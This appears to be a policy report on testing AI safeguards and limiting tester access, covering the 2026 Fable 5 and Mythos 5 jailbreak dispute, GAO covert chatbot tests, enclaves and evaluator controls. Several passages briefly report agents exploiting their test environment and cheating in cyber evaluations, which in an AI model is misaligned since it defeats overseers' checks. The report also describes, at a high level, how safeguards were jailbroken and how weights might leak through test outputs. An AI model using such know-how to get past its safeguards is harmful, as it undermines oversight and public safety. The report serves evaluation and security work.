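A customer with an ordinary account can also misuse a tested model after its release by getting past its safeguards, without a leak or a dishonest official. Testing before release offers limited protection against this, because testers judge one model with one set of safeguards over a few days or weeks. After release, many more people try to defeat the safeguards, and the developer keeps changing them.

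In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government intervened over a reported safeguard failure.

### One model sold as two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks the safeguards against hacking. On 9 June, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In Fable 5, one program monitors the model's internal activity, and a second model examines anything that looks suspicious. If they flag a request as hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Opus 4.8 also answers most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected.

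A user who completely defeated these safeguards would gain a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote exploits for a version of Firefox that lacked some of its usual protections. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged all but 3 of 410 runs. That is a good result against users who don't try to hide the purpose of their requests. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model may have done some useful work first.

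### What governments knew before the release

UK AISI tested Mythos 5's abilities and safeguards, and found that early checkpoints were about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but did not finish Cooling Tower. It also did not finish Doing Life, a newer range with some basic defences, though it often reached step 21 of 23.

UK AISI then attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these interim results from a shortened testing period, and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

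The US government's role before the launch is less clear. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others to attack the safeguards before launch, but it did not name an agency. On 30 June it said that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict, and it does not specify whether CAISI tested the originals before or after the launch. A pre-launch test is plausible, because CyberScoop had reported that Anthropic was already giving CAISI and UK AISI access to its models and classifiers. The formal review under Executive Order 14409 did not exist yet, because Trump had signed the order only a week before the launch.

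Both governments could therefore have known that the safeguards were good but imperfect. Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, which lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards.

### How a clean result expires

Anthropic's external bug bounty, which pays people to find jailbreaks, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. To see how much reassurance this offers, suppose that skilled people find such jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour of effort. The chance that they find none in *H* hours is then

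e^(−rH).

If testers find ways past the safeguards at an average rate of three per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is about 5%. Finding none therefore makes higher rates unlikely, but it doesn't rule out lower rates, many of which would still be a problem once the model is public. If 1,000 people each spend ten hours trying, they add 10,000 hours of effort, ten times as much as the test.

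| Rate of discovery | Chance that 1,000 hours of testing find nothing | Chance that 10,000 hours after release find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 90% | 63% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 99% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that people who try to jailbreak the model after release are as skilled as the testers, but most customers aren't. The developer can also ban accounts and fix weaknesses, but only those it notices, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

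According to the system card, Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but it didn't expect the safeguards to hold forever. It planned to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for its staff to catch them before anyone used them widely, and it began keeping customer data for 30 days partly for this purpose. To assess whether the public is safe, testers therefore also have to judge how quickly the developer notices and repairs a failure, and they can't observe much of that before release.

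Developers also change safeguards on purpose. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that they permitted some work on vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic. That may be sensible for a model much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, but a tester who had approved Fable 5's safeguards in June would have to check Opus 5 and its safeguards separately. Results about a model's abilities stay valid longer because the weights of a released version don't change, although better tools can still increase what it can do.

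### The directive of 12 June

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

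Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
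| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations; Glasswing partners abroad still waiting |

The approvals of 26 June went to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been available for three days before going offline for nearly three weeks.

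### The dispute over the jailbreak

Bove reports that the administration feared hostile users could get past the safeguards. Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that no tester had found a universal one. It said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a problem. By 30 June the company had compared Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

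If these results are right, the reported jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but CAISI or Amazon could repeat the comparison, so a false claim would have been risky.

Officials had less information when they issued the directive. They knew someone had bypassed the safeguards within days of the launch, and they could reasonably worry about what else the method might get the model to do. In about two days, UK AISI had gone from getting single answers to getting several steps of a malicious task. A short pause to investigate would have been defensible.

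However, the directive was poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who could still use Fable 5 under the directive. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose partners could already use its hacking abilities without a jailbreak.

Anthropic objected that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. That is probably true, since the company says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

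### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that result is weak evidence of how well it would block other techniques. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to assign staff to work with the testers, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. These measures may matter more than the new classifier because they shorten the time between a failure and its repair.

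Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale considers how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. An agreed scale would give officials a better reason to act than the existence of a jailbreak alone. But companies whose products depend on the scores shouldn't be the only ones setting the scale.

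None of the published changes gave Anthropic a way to check nationality. When the controls ended, the company simply no longer had to.

### The auditors' covert tests

GAO did not tell the developers about its chatbot tests in spring 2026, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. This let the auditors see whether a company would notice a suspicious customer, which is hard to test before release, when the developer knows who the testers are.

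GAO investigators randomly assigned two of the four platforms to the explosives scenario and two to the electrical grid. They got past every platform's safeguards within 12 hours and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". The companies' monitoring did not stop them in time. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

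One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts. GAO's Kevin Walsh said the company's representatives described a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals, and another share as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. The safeguards evidently worked much of the time, but a patient user can ignore hundreds of failed prompts and keep the few useful answers.

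GAO noted that, besides running few trials, it tested only the versions available at the time and did not try every instruction the models gave. The scenarios differed between platforms, so the results cannot be used to rank them. Some answers contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match a scheduled event.

Anthropic objected that GAO's tests included no comparison with what someone could learn without AI. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. This is the most important gap, because the tests show that the safeguards failed but not how much that would help an attacker. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, GAO also tested that spring's consumer models, not Fable 5. The tests left out hacking too, so they are poor evidence about the classifiers that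 Anthropic built against it.

GAO's results were already out of date when it published its report in November. OpenAI had tested its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the requests behind 325 responses and said it generally refused more of them, though GAO did not verify this. Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the failures and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO was right to keep its prompts from the public, but auditors who find a working jailbreak should give it to the developer privately within days.

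### Nationality as a test of the intended user

Limiting access by nationality has some advantages. The law was already in place, so the government could act within hours. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely to abuse a model that is good at hacking, and American courts can rarely reach them. But Joshua Schulte, who stole from the CIA, was an American citizen. When governments grant security clearances, they consider citizenship but also investigate the person.

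For a product open to the public, a rule barring foreign users excludes far too many people. If one foreign user in 100,000 would misuse the model, the government would bar 99,999 others to stop that person. That person would also have the strongest reason to borrow or steal an American's login, so the rule might mostly exclude people who would have done no harm.

The rule is also hard to apply inside a company. Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Greenberg Traurig warns that this could include indirect access through a company's own tools. For example, a Canadian programmer in Ohio might use an editor that sends requests to Fable 5 through an employer's account. Anthropic would see only the account, so checking passports when customers sign up would not solve the problem.

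The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model, whose safeguards the company urgently had to repair. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards before the launch. Any foreign nationals among them could not have tested repairs on the model itself, which probably slowed the work.

UK AISI's testers are presumably mostly foreign nationals too, and Anthropic's description of the directive mentions no exception for allies. The institute was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when the model came out. It had access to Mythos 5 by late July, but neither the institute nor Anthropic appears to have said whether it kept its access in June. If it lost access, the directive interrupted the government testers who had publicly reported the most progress against the safeguards, just when officials needed to know how fully a jailbreak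 could bypass them.

Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer for the model than its American partners, although many of the foreign partners defend software that Americans also use. If an engineer in Germany maintains a program that runs in American hospitals, keeping the model from that engineer can leave the hospitals exposed for longer.

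## How access can be limited without weakening the tests

An agency that limits access by nationality still has to decide what each tester can do with the model, for how long and on whose computers. Deeper access usually allows a better test but also means a larger loss if that access leaks.

### What deeper access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. With white-box access, testers can examine the whole model and train it further.

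Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a certain dangerous answer. Testers who ask 100 times have a 99% chance of never seeing it, and may wrongly report that the model can't produce it. If they can see the model's output probabilities, they can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This method works best for short answers with a known wording, and less well for network intrusions, which can succeed in many ways.

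Deeper access also helps a thief. Researchers have used these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and internal design. Testers who can retrain a model or study its classifiers learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several developers may carry knowledge from one to another, which no security software can prevent. Government analysts who test rival companies' models pose the same risk.

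In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of each kind of access. They rated the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous and plain queries as among the least, although someone could still train an imitation of the model on its answers. These ratings are only a rough guide to what an intelligence agency might lose, because they are expert judgements, Google supported the project, and its scope excluded government regulators.

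For hacking tests, the trade-off is milder than these ratings suggest. As far as UK AISI's public reports show, the models that attacked The Last Ones and Zero Energy needed tools, a large token budget and disabled safeguards, all of which are possible with black-box access. A government therefore needs a special reason to ask for the weights, such as a suspicion that the model is hiding its ability. Even then, the government could first ask to see the model's written reasoning, which can help testers tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it.

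Testers also need time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. The American review's 30 days include about 21 working days. Extra time lets testers repair faulty tests and repeat runs without deeper access, but it also gives anyone who steals a login longer to use it.

### Four ways to provide a model

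| Arrangement | What analysts can learn | What a thief could take | Who sees the logs | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a hosted model with normal safeguards | What a customer could get from it, and how well its safeguards hold | A login to the guarded model | The developer and the agency | The developer cancels the login |
| Hosted access with reduced safeguards | Most of what the model can do | A login to the unguarded model; exploits on the agency's machines | The developer and the agency | The developer cancels the login |
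| A copy inside a classified facility | All of this, plus the model's internals and its performance in secret tests | The weights | The agency | The agency deletes the copy, and the developer has to trust that it did |
| A jointly controlled secure enclave | Whatever both sides approved in advance | The approved results, or more if the hardware has a flaw | Both see what ran; only approved recipients see the results | The enclave shuts down after the job |

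Testers can get more than black-box access without receiving a copy of the model. Under an approach known as structured access, a developer can let them see probabilities or retrain the model through its own interface while the weights stay on its servers. UK AISI says that, as a trusted testing partner, it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, so testing with reduced safeguards doesn't require a copy either.

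A copy in a classified facility is the simplest way to keep tests secret, and the most dangerous for the developer. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking services.
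5. Those services' top-priority operations.

RAND wrote these levels for developers. They are also useful for judging a government laboratory, although they don't help with stolen logins. A laboratory that keeps out foreign hackers but doesn't guard against its own staff would fail at the third level, as Trenchant did. Even a perfectly guarded government copy cannot make the weights safer, because the developer keeps its own copy and a thief can choose the easier target.

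### The mutual secrecy problem

The NSA does not want a developer to read its classified tests, because the questions could reveal which foreign systems interest the agency, and the developer could train its next model on those questions. The developer does not want to hand over its model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of private models cannot work well unless it protects the privacy of both sides.

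Developers and agencies usually rely on promises. A developer can agree not to log the tests, or an agency can agree to delete the weights, but neither can easily check that the other has complied. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer's processor that the machine's operator can't look into, partly removes the need for such promises. Someone elsewhere can use a process called remote attestation to check which software is running in the enclave before sending it anything secret.

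OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing data securely, tried this in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The procedure that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe works as follows:

1. Each side provides a mock version of its secret material. The mock has the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher uses the mocks to write the test program, along with rules about what goes in, what comes out and when the program may run.
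3. Both sides read and sign the program without seeing each other's secrets.
4. The processor uses a key built into its hardware to sign a record of each layer of software on the machine. A verification service checks the record, and each side can confirm that it matches what they approved.
5. Each side sends its real material to the enclave through an encrypted channel.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the approved recipient, then shuts down and removes what remains.

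If someone changes the program so that it copies the weights, the record in step 4 no longer matches and the developer can withhold the weights. The agency can likewise withhold the questions if the developer changes the program so that it saves them.

The 2024 trial used public material in place of secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the British tests. In August 2026 Google ran a trial with real secrets. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American auditing institute, used unpublished questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light model rather than Google's strongest. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum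 (2026), who all work for Google, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method is particularly important for cybersecurity and government tests.

### What an enclave leaves open

The hardware may have flaws. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by disturbing the processor or reading traces it left behind. An agency that keeps the machine in its own building has physical access to it, which makes such attacks easier.

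An enclave can also leak information through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. A large model runs on many chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for larger tests. In their trial, the researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide.

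Both sides must trust the chip's maker and the operator of the verification service, which were Nvidia and Microsoft in the 2024 trial. Anyone can run a verification service, but the chip's key still comes from its maker. In the 2026 trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that hosted the test, and an intelligence agency would probably want a different host.

Computing speed is a smaller problem than people's time. The 2024 report puts the slowdown from the enclave at under 5%, or at most 46 minutes on a 15.4-hour run like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy. Agreeing on and running the small 2024 test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and the computation took only 71 seconds of that. At that rate, if analysts revised a test 40 times and both sides had to approve each version, they would spend nearly 19 hours on calls. Analysts should therefore make most of their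 revisions on the mock versions.

Approving the results is harder. If only a score may leave the enclave, analysts can't check the transcript for cheating, which UK AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations. If whole transcripts may leave, the developer may fear that a hostile test program could hide pieces of the weights in them. A size limit reduces that risk. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, or roughly 300 megabytes of text at four characters per token. A thief would need about 3,400 transcripts of that size to carry out one terabyte of weights. The limit can therefore be high enough for full transcripts and still protect the weights, but it won't stop an exploit or a list of flaws from leaking, because those are small.

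Neither trial involved an agent attacking a network. To test that, an agency could put the model in an enclave inside its own building and keep the practice network outside the enclave. The model could send commands to the network, but analysts couldn't see its weights, and the developer would have no connection through which to observe the test. This design seems promising, but it would also prevent the developer from noticing if analysts used the model for espionage, so the agency would need someone outside the testing team to check the record of what ran.

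### Controls on the people who test

Most other protections are ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend many of them for outside evaluators, and government laboratories could use the same ones:

- *Named accounts and hardware keys.* Each analyst has a separate login, which works only with a small physical device. A thief who guesses or buys the password still can't get in, but the analyst can lend someone both.
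- *Expiry.* The account closes automatically on a set date. The system must also end any open session, which is what Joshua Schulte used at the CIA.
- *Usage limits.* A budget for each task makes unusual use easier to notice. It has to be generous, because a single attempt at a range can take 100 million tokens.
- *Two-person approval.* A second person must agree before anyone copies weights, switches off safeguards or opens an internet connection. If each of two people would wrongly approve 1 request in 100, and they decide independently, both would wrongly approve only 1 in 10,000. If one is the other's boss, the rate may be close to 1 in 100.
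- *Logs that testers can't change.* Someone outside the team has to read them.
- *Marked outputs.* An agency can give each analyst a slightly different copy of a report. Six sentences with two possible wordings each make 2^6, or 64, versions, enough to tell 50 analysts apart. Developers can also watermark a model's answers. A mark identifies the account that leaked, though not necessarily the person, and a careful thief can remove it.
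- *Separation of findings from access.* The people who run the model don't keep the full list of flaws, and the people who get the flaws patched don't have a login to the model. One stolen account then exposes less.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for the technical controls in their list. That works when the developer hosts the model, but a developer can't close an account on a classified network that it doesn't run. An agency that takes a copy of the model therefore has to apply these controls itself and let someone check that it has.

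### Which control fits which failure

The closest precedent for model weights leaking through approved testers is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta let approved outside researchers download the model, and its weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hosted access would have prevented this by letting the researchers use the model without downloading it.

| Failure | Control most likely to have stopped it | How it could still have failed |
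|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Hosted access instead of downloads | A researcher could have shared a login |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Named accounts with hardware keys, limited to the contractor's own machines | The contractor's employee could have sent requests for the group |
| Vault 7 | Ending open sessions; blocking removable drives | Colleagues shared administrators' passwords |
| Trenchant | A second approver for copying; logs read outside the team | The approver might have deferred to a senior manager |
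| NSA hacking tools | Unknown, because the NSA has not explained the loss | |
| SharePoint flaws, 2025 (suspected leak) | Leaving out attack code; marking each partner's notice | The attackers may have found the flaws themselves |
| UK AISI's July tests | A short list of permitted sites | An agent could have misused a permitted site |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Checking before each run that the machine can't reach the internet | Someone could have changed the settings later |
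| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Test machines with no physical route to the internet | An agent could have left harmful files for staff to carry out |

It is uncertain how well these controls would have worked in the Mythos Preview case. If the contractor's employee knowingly shared access, as Bloomberg's account suggests, a hardware key would have made sharing less convenient but not impossible. Monitoring for unusual use might have ended the access in less than two weeks.

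Enclaves protect against a tester copying a model, and there is no public case of a government tester doing so. An enclave would not have stopped the Mythos group, which did not need the weights. Most of the documented failures called for cheaper, more routine measures, which an agency should have in place before it spends money on enclaves.

To prevent accidents, the network boundary has to withstand the model being tested. OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in their test environment, according to The Indian Express, so a list of permitted sites helps only if the agent can't break the software that enforces it. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own accident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test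 design, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It therefore lost about two months of its most sensitive testing because of the accident. Stricter controls in July would probably have allowed more testing over the summer.

### Standards for outside evaluators

Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no international standard sets out how developers should give outsiders access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give independent evaluators "appropriate" access without saying how much that is. Executive Order 14409 is similarly vague about how well government testers should guard their access, requiring "appropriate" protections.

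Charnock and colleagues try to fill the European gap with three levels of access. Black-box access and basic information would be enough for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a large jump in ability, and white-box access would suit a step-change or a case where the release decision depends on the result. Mythos Preview would probably qualify for white-box access. That seems excessive for a hacking test if a model without safeguards has already completed the attack, because testers then know it can break into a network and would gain little from access to its weights.

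Another standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are testing. Tying access to purpose is sensible, but the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary.

Government bodies are working on more detailed rules. NIST says its collaboration with OpenMined will use the enclave software in evaluations and inform voluntary standards. In October UK AISI began work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, though AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not want to impose requirements. An agency could still write specific terms from voluntary standards into its agreements, such as how many hours it has to report a lost login.

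### Whether controls let developers steer the review

Hosting a test helps a developer protect its model, but it also lets the developer read the questions, delay an account, limit the number of runs or end access early. The developer can justify each decision on security grounds. It could also use a lack of staff as an excuse, since its employees have to set up and supervise the access.

A limit on the number of runs can spoil a test even if it looks reasonable. Suppose a model completes a certain attack 10% of the time. If the developer allows ten runs, there is a 35% chance that every run fails and the testers miss the capability. They would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 29 runs would total about $4,900, which is trivial for a large developer. Cost would therefore rarely justify such a limit, and the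 limit adds little security if the testers already have the model without safeguards.

The objection is much weaker against hardware keys, expiry dates, outside log readers and marked reports, because these hardly affect what analysts can learn. The agency can also run most of them itself. It should readily accept these controls and resist those that limit how much it can test. It could also fix the number of runs in advance, extend the deadline when the developer causes a delay, and publish how often that happened.

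Giving the agency a copy of the model would remove most of the developer's influence during the test, but the developer could still refuse to supply the next model. Governments can also interfere, as the White House reportedly did with British testing in September 2026. According to The Indian Express, UK AISI wrote that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. An enclave in London would not have helped, because Anthropic would still have had to send the weights there.

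Developers can also influence a review by submitting one checkpoint and releasing another. An enclave could help detect this by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. The developer could later give an outside auditor the released model's fingerprint to compare with the recorded one, without revealing the weights. Even a small adjustment would change the fingerprint, so a mismatch would be a reason to test again but wouldn't prove that the developer had cheated.
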